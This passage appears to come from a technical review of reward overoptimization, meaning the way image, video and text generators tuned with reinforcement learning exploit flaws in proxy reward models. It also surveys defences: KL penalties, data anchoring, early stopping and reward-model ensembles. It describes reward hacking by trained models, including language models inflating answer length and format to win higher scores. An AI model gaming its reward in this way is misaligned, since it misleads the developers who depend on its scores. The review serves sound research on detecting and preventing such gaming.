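|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.63 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 22.40 |
| No penalty, 400 steps | 0.94 | 0.62 | 5.66 | 21.85 |
| Weight 0.04, 400 steps | 0.72 | 1.14 | 11.51 | 22.54 |
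| Weight 0.04, 1,200 steps | 0.90 | 0.89 | 10.04 | 21.96 |

With the KL penalty applied throughout training, all three gold ratings rose and then fell as GenEval accuracy, a rule-based proxy, climbed from 0.63 to 0.72 and then 0.90. The text curve has the same shape. The penalty did not prevent the decline, but it left the model with much better ratings at 0.90 than the unpenalized model had at 0.94. These accuracies are too far apart to show how much of that lead would remain at equal accuracy.

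Preference scorers and aesthetic rewards provide weaker evidence. *PRDP* (2024) trained DDPO without a penalty on the LAION aesthetic predictor for 250 epochs, using the names of 45 animals as prompts. DDPO ended up producing similar images for every prompt, while PRDP, which includes a KL penalty, still drew the requested animals. The two methods also differ in how they learn from the reward, so the penalty may not fully explain the difference. *iADD* (2026) compares methods at equal reward and then at equal diversity. Adding a DPOK-style penalty reduced reward hacking, but the result was still worse than that of the paper's own method without a penalty.

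A single fixed penalty weight may not work well. In *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, Fan, Wei and colleagues adjust the strength automatically, because a strong penalty limits the reward while a weak one allows hacking. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) makes the penalty weaker for low-scoring images, which need large corrections, and stronger for high-scoring ones, where exploitation is more likely. According to the paper, this speeds up training without lowering final performance.

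### Why a penalty can fail

A KL penalty doesn't correct the proxy's mistakes, even with ideal tuning. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce two pictures, but the proxy scores the worse one 0.1 higher. The formula in *GARDO* implies that ideal tuning with a penalty weight of 0.04 makes the worse picture $e^{0.1/0.04}$, or about 12, times as likely as the better one.

A more extreme failure is possible if the reward has heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues proved that a model can then achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model. It does this by behaving exactly like the reference model nearly all the time and very occasionally producing an output with an extremely high score.

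Suppose that, under the reference model, the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$. A score above 1,000 then occurs once in a million outputs. If tuning raises this to once in a thousand, the average reward rises by about 2 points, because the outputs above 1,000 average 2,000. The KL divergence is only 0.006 nats. Tuning could also add 2 points by raising the frequency of scores above a million from once in a trillion outputs to once in a million. The divergence would then be about 460 times smaller.

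The penalty therefore hardly discourages the trick, and more than 99.8% of the outputs are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With a light-tailed bell curve, by contrast, 0.006 nats would allow a gain of at most 0.11 standard deviations.

They also searched for word sequences that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored highly. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. This result and the light-tailed scores they found in ordinary text make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for the reward models they tested.

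It is also an unlikely explanation for the image failures described so far. GenEval and text-rendering scores can't exceed 1, and for a reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the average gain at $K$ nats to $\sqrt{K/2}$, or about 0.05 at 0.006 nats. Flow-GRPO provides further protection by subtracting the group's mean reward from each image's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 24, the result can't exceed $\sqrt{23}$, or about 4.8, however large the raw reward. Training against an unbounded learned scorer without this scaling would be riskier.

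### Restraining steps instead of pictures

For images, the penalty applies to the path KL, which covers the whole denoising sequence. In theory, this need not matter. *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, for diffusion models that choose actions, that penalizing the path gives the same best model as penalizing the final output. The best model can change how often each output occurs while reaching it by the same paths as the reference model, so its path KL is no larger than the KL of its final output.

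That argument requires that the starting noise not influence the finished image. Flow-GRPO's usual sampler doesn't meet this condition, and real training stops before reaching the best model anyway. The KL term can then penalize changes that don't affect the images. Passaro and colleagues note that many methods further weaken the link between this term and the finished images by weighting the steps with rules of thumb.

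A penalty can also fail to stop visible damage. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tuned the video generator Cosmos2.5 with a KL weight of 0.1, the highest they tried. The KL divergence levelled off around the middle of training, yet videos from a later checkpoint had unnatural noisy textures. They attribute this to tuning leading the generator to partly denoised videos unlike any in the reference model's training data. The reference model's predictions are unreliable on such videos, so comparing them with the tuned model's predictions is a poor way to detect the damage.

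There may be a simpler reason, which is that a stable divergence isn't necessarily a small one. Suppose 90% of a tuned model's pictures have a texture that the reference model produces once in a thousand. Whatever the route, the path KL must then be at least

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.001}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.999}\approx5.9\text{ nats}$$

A KL divergence of 5.9 nats looks tiny if the training code averages it instead of adding it up. Over 10 steps and the 65,536 numbers in a Stable Diffusion 3.5 picture, the average is 0.000009 nats per number per step. A developer could see a flat line near zero while nearly every picture has the flaw.

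The effect of a KL penalty also depends on the reference model. Image generators can perform poorly without guidance towards the prompt. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the generator Z-Image scored 0.26 on GenEval without guidance and 0.67 with a guidance scale of 5, while its DeQA rating rose from 3.02 to 3.92. A penalty on drift from the unguided model therefore pulls the tuned model towards bad pictures. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* uses the guided model as the reference instead. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure* argues that limiting drift is not enough, so its method preserves the part of each update that agrees with the effect of guidance.

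### Penalizing only the suspicious pictures

GARDO (gated and adaptive regularization with diversity-aware optimization) applies the KL penalty to only about 10% of the pictures in each batch. It selects those that the proxy ranks much higher than the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward do. For example, if the proxy is text accuracy and a picture beats 90% of its batch on that, but only 20% on aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward, its suspicion score is 0.90 minus the average of the other two, 0.25, which is 0.65. The percentage of penalized pictures rises and falls with the suspicion scores of recent batches.

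GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model after at most 100 steps, or sooner if the divergence passes a threshold. A run of 2,000 steps therefore has at least about 20 resets, and the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original generator. It acts more like a limit on how fast the model changes, similar to the one built into PPO that seemed to help in the text experiments. GARDO also multiplies the advantage of each above-average picture by the picture's distance from the most similar one in its group, which favours good pictures that are also unusual.

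The table gives results from *GARDO* after 2,000 steps on GenEval. The runs with no penalty and with an ordinary KL penalty both leave out division by the spread of rewards, so they differ only in the penalty.

| Run | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.9 |
| Ordinary penalty, weight 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
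| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned as fast as the unpenalized run and avoided most of its damage. Its HPSv3 and PickScore ratings were still slightly below the starting model's. The run with the ordinary KL penalty rated above the starting model on both, but its GenEval score was much lower than GARDO's. Much of GARDO's gain over the unpenalized run came from its diversity term, and HPSv3 fell to 8.61 when that term was removed. ImageReward and aesthetic predictor scores were also better than the unpenalized run's, but they are weaker evidence because GARDO uses both models to choose which pictures to penalize.

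GARDO did better with DiffusionNFT, reaching 0.95 on GenEval after 400 steps, with HPSv3 (12.17) and PickScore (22.59) both higher than the starting model's. In the text-rendering experiment, HPSv3 and ImageReward still declined slowly with longer training. Between steps 600 and 1,400, they fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and from 0.92 to 0.87, respectively, while accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96.

### Anchoring the model to data

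Ye and colleagues replace the usual penalty with one that uses a fixed set of images or videos. Their method, data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL), continues ordinary diffusion training on this set while rewarding the model's own high-scoring outputs. The set can be real data or samples that the original generator made in advance.

DDRL reverses the direction of the KL divergence used in the usual penalty, so it averages over the reference data rather than the tuned model's outputs. The earlier example of a reference model that produces photographs and drawings equally often applies here too.

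| Share of drawings after tuning | Usual KL divergence | Reversed KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99.99% | 0.69 | 3.91 |

The usual KL divergence levels off at 0.69 nats as the photographs disappear, so the penalty barely increases during the last stage of the collapse. The reversed KL divergence grows without limit because it penalizes the model for assigning low probability to any photograph in the data.

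Reversing the divergence alone would change which model is best under a given reward. Ye and colleagues prove that transforming the reward in a particular way restores the usual optimum. They leave this transformation out of their practical algorithm to keep its reward scale comparable with that of other methods, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to the algorithm.

The DDRL test used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with text rendering as the proxy and images from the untuned generator as the anchor. The vote column gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against DDRL minus the percentage it lost.

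| Model | Text accuracy | ImageReward | Votes relative to DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.57 | 1.13 | – |
| DanceGRPO | 0.85 | 0.80 | −53.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.85 | 1.03 | −22.1 |
| DDRL | 0.82 | 1.14 | 0 |

DDRL gave up about two points of text accuracy and kept ImageReward at its starting level. People clearly preferred its pictures because the other methods' pictures tended to become simple scenes with large captions in the middle. The voters didn't compare any tuned model with the starting model in this test.

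Ye and colleagues compared videos from the original Cosmos2.5 generator with videos from versions trained for 256 iterations. Two Flow-GRPO runs with different penalty weights and one DanceGRPO run each won only 4% to 8% of comparisons with the original and lost 32% to 84%. DDRL won 32% and lost 16%, with the rest tied. For the main comparison, Ye and colleagues halved the training to reduce the damage in the competing methods. With this shorter training, the penalized Flow-GRPO run's proxy reward on videos made from text alone stayed at 0.408, while DDRL's reached 0.604.

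The older methods did better in the votes on these shorter runs. On videos made from text, the original generator trailed DDRL by 22.9 points, DanceGRPO by 10.5 and Flow-GRPO by 6.7, so both older methods may have improved on the original when training stopped sooner. On videos that continued a given image, the original generator trailed DDRL by 4.2 points, less than either older method did. DDRL was ahead in every setting, but part of its large advantage at 256 iterations came from training the other methods long enough to make the generator worse.

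### Rewarding the right distribution

Passaro and colleagues keep the usual penalty and add a term that depends on the finished pictures. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning more generally, penalizing changes in how often an agent reaches each state instead of changes in the actions it picks there. In four realistic simulated environments, this prevented reward hacking while still allowing the true reward to rise. However, Kwa and colleagues show that the heavy-tail problem applies to this kind of penalty as well.

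The difficulty with images is that variety belongs to a set of pictures, while reinforcement learning needs a score for each one. DFR (distributional functional rewards), the method from Passaro and colleagues, calculates how much a measure of the whole set would change if one picture became slightly more common. A picture earns extra reward if that change would bring the set closer to the reference model or make it more varied. For the maximum mean discrepancy, the extra reward is

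$$r_{\text{extra}}(x)=\mathbb E_{x'\sim p_\theta}\big[\rho(x,x')\big]-\mathbb E_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[\rho(x,y)\big]$$

where $\rho$ is a distance between two compressed images. The first part rewards a picture for differing from the tuned model's other pictures, and the second penalizes it for differing from the reference model's.

Suppose each picture is a single number and $\rho$ is the ordinary distance between numbers. The reference pictures are 0, 2 and 4, and the tuned model has produced 4, 4, 4 and 2. The picture at 2 is on average 2 away from the others in its group and 1.33 away from the reference pictures, so its reward is 2 − 1.33 = 0.67. Each picture at 4 is on average 0.67 away from the others in its group and 2 away from the reference pictures, so its reward is 0.67 − 2 = −1.33. Training therefore shifts probability away from 4, the value the model was converging on. A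 second version of DFR uses the Fréchet distance instead of the maximum mean discrepancy, and a third uses DreamSim to reward variety alone.

Passaro and colleagues compared DFR with RAM at the first checkpoint to reach each threshold score. For GenEval, the threshold was 0.96, which RAM reached only with a weight of 2. For text rendering, the table uses RAM's best result, at a weight of 5.

| Method | GenEval: Fréchet distance | GenEval: diversity | Text: Fréchet distance | Text: diversity |
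|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAM with KL penalty only | 120 | 0.174 | 137 | 0.192 |
| DFR, maximum mean discrepancy | 111 | 0.196 | 125 | 0.197 |
| DFR, DreamSim | 114 | 0.225 | 136 | 0.224 |

The DreamSim version increased diversity by 29% on GenEval and 17% on text rendering. The maximum mean discrepancy version reduced drift more and needed only eight reference pictures per prompt. The extra terms made each training step 3% to 9% longer. The maximum mean discrepancy version took 22% longer than RAM to reach the text-rendering threshold, while the DreamSim version took only about 1% longer.

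These gains exceed what tuning the penalty weight could achieve, since no RAM run that reached the same score did better on drift or diversity. They are still partial, as the most diverse GenEval model had lost a quarter of the starting model's diversity. ImageReward and PickScore ratings were about the same as RAM's, so the evidence for DFR is limited to drift and diversity. It's unknown whether the extra terms would delay a fall in the gold reward if training continued.

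## Can the right stopping point be found?

Early stopping needs no change to the training method. A developer saves copies of the generator during the run and keeps the one from just before the gold reward began to fall. The developer can't identify that copy from the proxy reward, which keeps rising through the decline, so they need another signal. They can recognize a peak only after that signal has dropped, so the run has to continue past the best checkpoint.

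### Signals from outside the proxy

For each method they compared, Black and colleagues judged by eye when the model began to deteriorate and took their sample pictures from the last checkpoint before that. This works for failures as obvious as speckle, but subtler damage can go unnoticed for a while. In Yang and colleagues' run on DiT-Reward, ratings from two language models had already peaked by the time the damage became obvious.

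A held-out scorer, one not used in training, can give an earlier warning. Black and colleagues also tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward with four prompts and tracked the LAION aesthetic score. For "four wolves in the park", that score dropped within 25,000 generated images, or about 98 rounds of training. They report significant overoptimization for this prompt only. Because they tuned one model on all four prompts, a checkpoint that was too late for the wolf prompt may have been too early for another, such as the one about a dog on the moon.

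Held-out scorers also disagree. In Liu and colleagues' penalized GenEval run, the final model scored higher than the starting model on ImageReward but slightly lower on DeQA. A developer watching DeQA might have stopped training much sooner than one watching ImageReward, who would have had reason to continue.

The developer must also decide what counts as a decline. *GARDO* adopts a definition in which reward hacking occurs if a model that maximizes the proxy reward has a lower true reward than the reference model. A developer who used this as a stopping rule would stop far too late, after losing the entire gain. On the logarithmic curve fitted to text, the gold reward returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

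Human votes avoid the scorers' biases, but tracking quality across a training run takes many votes. Suppose one checkpoint beats the starting model in 60% of votes and a later one in 55%. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes about 800 votes on each, or 16,000 for a run with 20 checkpoints. In the evaluation by Kim and colleagues, three people judged 60 sets of pictures, which can reveal a large difference between finished models but not a gradual decline. Using a scorer to narrow the choice to two or three checkpoints, then asking people to vote only on those, would require fewer votes.

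### Stopping rules based on the proxy

Kim and colleagues get a stopping point from the proxy itself. At each checkpoint, they count how many of the tuned model's pictures score higher than the starting model's, and they choose the earliest checkpoint at which this count is highest. Unlike an average score, the count has a fixed ceiling. If 96 of 100 pictures win at step 300 and no later checkpoint does better, they choose step 300, even if the average score doubles by step 900. Training that only widens the margins of pictures that already win therefore doesn't change the stopping point.

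The rule still inherits the proxy's errors. ImageReward, for example, often overrates pictures with the wrong number of objects, and a generator that learns to produce such pictures is credited with wins for them. As Kim and colleagues point out, a scorer closer to human judgment therefore improves both the training and the choice of checkpoint.

They tested this with TextNorm, a reward that compares a picture's score for its own prompt with its scores for similar but wrong prompts, such as "three dogs" instead of "two dogs". Human raters found that models trained and selected with TextNorm matched their prompts better than those trained and selected with ImageReward or PickScore. With reinforcement learning, however, the better match came with lower image quality. TextNorm mainly measures how well a picture matches its prompt, so a rule that counts TextNorm wins was unlikely to detect this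 decline.

Passaro and colleagues check the proxy score on test prompts every 10 steps and end training once it reaches a threshold. This rule stops when the model is good enough and doesn't try to locate the gold reward's peak. It suits rule-based rewards because a developer can often say in advance how accurate the lettering or object counts need to be.

### When the judge also picks the checkpoint

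A scorer used to choose a checkpoint no longer gives an independent measure of its quality, partly because the highest rating is likely to be high partly by luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each one's average rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 20 ratings will be about 0.037 too high on average. If the developer also tries five penalty weights, as Kim and colleagues did in some of their experiments, there are 100 candidates and the excess grows to 0.05. Rating the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this upward bias.

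Testing on new prompts doesn't remove the scorer's biases. If the scorer favours saturated colours, as the proxy does, the developer will stop too late, and evaluating the result with the same scorer won't reveal the mistake. Ban and colleagues ran this risk by using Gemini both to choose the stopping point and to evaluate the result.

The scorer is still useful for choosing a checkpoint, because picking among 20 checkpoints exploits its flaws far less than thousands of training updates would. But a different judge should rate the chosen model. Wang and colleagues did something similar in their GenEval and text-rendering runs, where they monitored PickScore during training but left it out of the final gold score. The comparison by Passaro and colleagues also keeps selection and evaluation separate, because it measures drift and diversity, which were not used to choose the checkpoints.

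### How far the stopping point moves

A developer can't rely on a step count from an earlier paper, because the runs without a KL penalty in the GRPO-Guard experiments had very different lengths.

| Generator and algorithm | Reward | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 1,860 |
| | PickScore | 1,020 |
| | Text rendering | 480 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 1,260 |
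| | Text rendering | 540 |

These figures show where the researchers ended each run, which was too late for the rule-based rewards. The damage appeared around the middle of training. For text rendering on Stable Diffusion, that would be near step 240, before some of the other runs had made much progress.

The stopping point also depends on the algorithm. Corrected clipping prevented nearly all the damage from training on text rendering over the same 480 steps. In *GARDO*, 400 steps of unpenalized training on GenEval with DiffusionNFT lowered the HPSv3 rating more than 2,000 steps of another unpenalized run did. The reward can matter as much, even when the algorithm stays the same. Hong and colleagues' HPS run collapsed, so they could show far fewer steps of it than of their object-detector run.

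### Adjusting the strength after training

Another approach is to tune the generator once, possibly too far, and then reduce the tuning's effect when generating pictures. Jena and colleagues prove that some restraint is always necessary. The highest possible average reward comes from producing only the highest-scoring picture for each prompt, so unrestrained training favours collapse even with a perfect scorer. Searching for the right KL penalty by trial took them 256 GPU-hours for each pairing of a generator with a scorer, because they tried eight weights at 32 GPU-hours each.

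A cheaper adjustment is available if the developer used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions to them. Multiplying the additions by a factor $\alpha'$ between 0 and 1 gives an intermediate model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha'\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

Clark and colleagues proposed this scaling along with DRaFT. Jena and colleagues show that it is equivalent to penalizing changes to the weights with strength $\alpha$, where $\alpha'=1/(1+\alpha)$. The proof assumes that the training loss is a simple bowl around the tuned weights, which may not hold all the way back to the starting model.

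Their own method, annealed importance guidance, blends the two models' predictions during denoising. The starting model gets the weight

$$\gamma(t)=1-\left(\frac{T-t}{T}\right)^p$$

and the tuned model gets the rest. With $p=2$, the starting model has full control at first, 75% of the weight halfway through and none at the end. The schedule relies on early steps settling the composition and later ones adding detail, which fits the finding in *DiverseGRPO* that early steps matter most for variety. The starting model can therefore supply varied layouts, and the tuned model can finish them in the style that the scorer prefers.

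Jena and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion XL, each tuned with DRaFT on PickScore and on HPSv2. Their method gave the best trade-off between reward and diversity for the PickScore models and had a smaller advantage for the HPSv2 models. LoRA scaling tended to beat the KL penalty on PickScore, but the order reversed on HPSv2. The plots show only the proxy reward, so they don't show where the gold reward peaks.

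In a user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes after seeing nine pictures from each model side by side, which let them notice repetition. They preferred the blended model to the unrestrained one for both diversity and quality, but the study did not compare it with a KL penalty or LoRA scaling. The method also did little to make pictures match their prompts better. If the starting model lays out three wolves instead of four, the tuned model takes over too late to add another. The method therefore suits style rewards better than GenEval.

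### Changing the KL penalty without retraining

Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, aim to reproduce what training with a different KL penalty would have given. Because ideal tuning with penalty weight $\beta$ weights pictures by $e^{r/\beta}$, a weighted product of the starting and tuned distributions gives

$$p_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\;p_\beta^{\,\lambda}\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\lambda r/\beta}$$

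which is the ideal model for a penalty weight of $\beta/\lambda$. In the earlier example of cat pictures, a weight of 0.25 produced 98% drawings. Blending that model with the starting model at $\lambda=0.5$ gives 88%, exactly as training with a weight of 0.5 would.

Nobody can calculate this product for finished pictures, so DeRaDiff applies it to each denoising step. When both models use the same amount of noise, the centre of the blended step is simply

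$$\mu_{\text{new}}=(1-\lambda)\,\mu_{\text{ref}}+\lambda\,\mu_{\text{tuned}}$$

At $\lambda=0.5$, the shift from the reference model's prediction is half as large, so the KL divergence at that step falls to a quarter. Blending the predictions at each step only approximates blending the finished distributions, and generation needs predictions from both networks.

To test the approximation, Manujith and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL at six penalty weights with Diffusion-DPO, a version of DPO for image generators. They then used the model trained at a weight of 2,000 to approximate the others. The table gives average scores on 500 prompts, multiplied by 100. The penalty weights are on a different scale from those in earlier sections.

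| Penalty weight | PickScore, trained | PickScore, imitated | HPSv2, trained | HPSv2, imitated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22.73 | 22.43 | 28.69 | 28.52 |
| 1,000 | 23.14 | 22.96 | 29.19 | 29.18 |
| 2,000 | 23.13 | – | 29.21 | – |
| 5,000 | 23.11 | 23.12 | 29.16 | 29.11 |
| 8,000 | 23.12 | 23.09 | 29.10 | 29.02 |
| 10,000 | 23.08 | 23.05 | 29.03 | 28.97 |

Among the trained models, both scores rise slightly as the penalty weakens, then drop when it reaches 500. DPO scores similarly rose and then fell in the text experiments. The imitations match the trained models more closely for stronger penalties than for weaker ones, which require a $\lambda$ above 1 and so extrapolate beyond the tuned model. It is therefore better to train with a weak penalty and strengthen it afterwards.

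Across all the blends with $\lambda$ up to 1, the average PickScore error was 0.036 points, or 0.15% of the mean score. That is more than half of the 0.06-point difference among the models trained with penalties from 1,000 to 10,000, so the method can identify a good range of penalties but not reliably the best one within it. This range may be enough, since one training run takes about 336 GPU-hours, and imitating four other penalties instead of training with them saves 80% of the computation.

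Manujith and colleagues also report that DeRaDiff undoes reward hacking. They took three models whose weak penalties had led to extreme colour and contrast, and used each to imitate the healthy model trained with a penalty of 2,000. They then measured the Fréchet distance between the resulting pictures and the healthy model's.

| Penalty weight of hacked model | $\lambda$ | Distance before | Distance after |
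|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.125 | 73.0 | 50.7 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 61.6 | 47.1 |
| 750 | 0.375 | 50.0 | 48.4 |

The improvement is large for the two worst models, but the comparison lacks two useful baselines. The first is the distance between two sets of pictures from the same model. With only 1,000 prompts, this can be well above zero, so the repair may be more complete than it looks. The second is the distance between the starting and healthy models. At $\lambda=0.125$, the starting model supplies 87.5% of each prediction, so without this baseline it is unclear from the figures whether DeRaDiff kept the benefits of tuning or mostly removed its effects.

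Someone still has to choose $\lambda$. Manujith and colleagues suggest automatically searching for the value with the highest PickScore, but PickScore was trained on the same collection of human choices they used to tune the generator. The search could therefore favour the same excesses as the tuning, so a different judge would have to check the result.

### What early stopping gives up

Stopping at the peak protects the gold reward but also ends progress on the proxy, which matters if the developer wants correct lettering or object counts for their own sake. Wang and colleagues warn that early stopping can leave a model under-optimized, and their FLUX.1-dev runs support this. With corrected clipping, the gold score ended above the starting model's, whereas the ordinary runs had lost some quality at almost the same proxy score.

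Early stopping would have sacrificed more in *GARDO*'s experiments with DiffusionNFT. With an ordinary KL penalty, the HPSv3 rating rose and then fell, so a developer relying on it would have kept the checkpoint at the peak, where GenEval accuracy was only 0.72. With a penalty on suspicious pictures only, the same algorithm reached 0.95 and a higher HPSv3 rating than that checkpoint. The apparent peak was therefore a limit of the training method, and both scores could still have improved.

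## Do several reward models resist better than one?

With several reward models, an image that exploits one model's mistake may still get a low score from the others. This changes the reward itself, whereas a KL penalty or early stopping only limits how far the generator can exploit a flawed reward model, without correcting the flaw.

Researchers use "ensemble" for two arrangements. The first is a set of copies of the same reward model, trained with different random seeds or different samples of the preference data. If the copies disagree about an output, the data did not determine its score. The second is a mixture of different scorers, such as PickScore and an object detector. Disagreement in a mixture doesn't necessarily mean that either scorer is wrong, because an attractive picture can contain the wrong number of deer. It can still be a useful warning, and *GARDO* uses it to select which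 pictures to penalize. Most of the text evidence concerns copies, while most of the image evidence concerns mixtures.

### Average, minimum or penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ from $k$ models into a single reward:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

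The last formula subtracts the variance of the scores, and $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement costs.

In the following invented example, three copies of a scorer rate four pictures of a deer in a forest, and $\lambda$ is 1.

| Picture | Scores from the three copies | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 2.8, 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| B | 1.2, 1.2, 3.0 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
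| C | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| D | 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 2.49 |

If only A, B and C are available, the mean picks A, even though one copy gives it a very low score. The worst case picks B, and the variance penalty picks C. The choice of C is odd, because no copy scores C higher than B. Under the penalty, an unusually high score counts against a picture as much as an unusually low one. With $\lambda=0.5$, the penalty would pick B.

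Now suppose the deer in picture D has five legs and all three copies miss this. Every rule picks D. D's scores vary no more than C's, so the disagreement between the copies doesn't reveal the error.

### Copies of a text reward model

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experimental design with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and a 1.4-billion-parameter language model wrote the answers. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds, which changed only the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

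The ensemble experiments used best-of-n selection up to n = 12,500 (8.4 nats), with proxies of 44 million parameters. At the largest n, the ensembles' gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the single-proxy average with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. The advantage would be smaller over a single proxy stopped at its peak gold reward. Gold reward did not decline when the ensemble used the worst-case or variance-penalized score. It did decline with noisy labels when the ensemble used the mean, since one proxy's large overestimate can still raise an average.

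With PPO, the ensemble's worst-case and variance-penalized rewards reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 was enough to stop the gold reward from declining and barely lowered the level it reached. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered that level substantially.

Coste and colleagues used PPO to train a language model on the mean score of several reward models, with noisy labels. The variance among the scores grew about 2.5-fold, so the language model was exploiting answers on which the reward models disagreed. With a penalty on the variance, it grew by only about 20%. Four or five reward models worked better than three, and the benefit added to the gains from larger reward models and more data.

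Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, obtained less encouraging results with human preference data. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then trained five reward models from each version, again with different seeds. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size let them compare ensembles whose members all came from the same version of T5 with ensembles whose members came from different versions.

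The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. For summaries of Reddit posts, selection with one of the largest reward models beat the starting model 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five reward models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90%. Using more cautious rules instead of the mean made little difference. Varying the pretraining takes a lot of compute because the underlying language model has to be trained several times.

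These win rates come from a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxies. Its ratings often fell during reinforcement learning when training used a single proxy or an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining. When the members had different pretraining, its ratings fell only with the smallest proxies. Ratings from PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, showed more decline.

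The source of the labels may explain why Coste and colleagues saw better results. They trained their proxies on labels from another reward model, which are probably easier for a neural network to reproduce than human labels.

### Errors that every copy shares

A short calculation shows how shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose each copy's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two copies have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average then has variance

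$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big)$$

With $\rho=0.5$, averaging five copies reduces the error variance to 60% of a single model's, and adding more copies can't bring it below 50%. The rest of a single model's variance, $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(k-1)/k$, is the expected variance among the copies' scores. With $\rho=0.9$, the average of five copies keeps 92% of a single model's error variance and the disagreement among them is only 8%, so the ensemble appears confident even though it is nearly as wrong as one model.

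Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors of this kind. A model trained for helpfulness on an ensemble wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the original post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, and every reward model extended that preference to lengths that the data did not cover. When models were trained for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they had fewer details that could be wrong.

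According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it for outputs far from the training data. Suppose three copies of a reward model add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for every extra 100 words. The worst-case reward still rises by 0.9 points per 100 words, so it never discourages length. The variance penalty eventually does, but with $\lambda=1$ only beyond 7,500 extra words.

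Ensembles that use less memory may share even more errors. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attaches ten scoring layers, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total, to a single language model. This adds little to the memory needed, but any feature missing from the shared network is missing from all ten scores.

### Cautious rewards for images

*Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests copies of a reward model on an image generator. Its method, BRAID, combines a cautious reward with a KL penalty. Uehara and colleagues trained a smaller network to predict the LAION aesthetic predictor's labels for 255,490 images from CLIP features. One version of BRAID trains four copies of this network on resampled data and uses the lowest score. They then tuned Stable Diffusion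 1.5 by backpropagation, with prompts such as "cat" and "dog".

Another version uses one network and subtracts a penalty that grows as a picture becomes less like the training images. With only one training image, the penalty would be

$$\hat g(x)=c\sqrt{1-\frac{s^2}{1+\eta}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity between the two pictures, from 0 to 1, and $c$ and $\eta$ are constants. With $\eta=0.1$, an identical picture has a penalty of $0.30c$ and an unrelated one has a penalty of $c$. The penalty can therefore discourage unfamiliar pictures even when several copies would agree about them. But it measures similarity using the network's own features, so it would miss a fifth leg that those features don't register.

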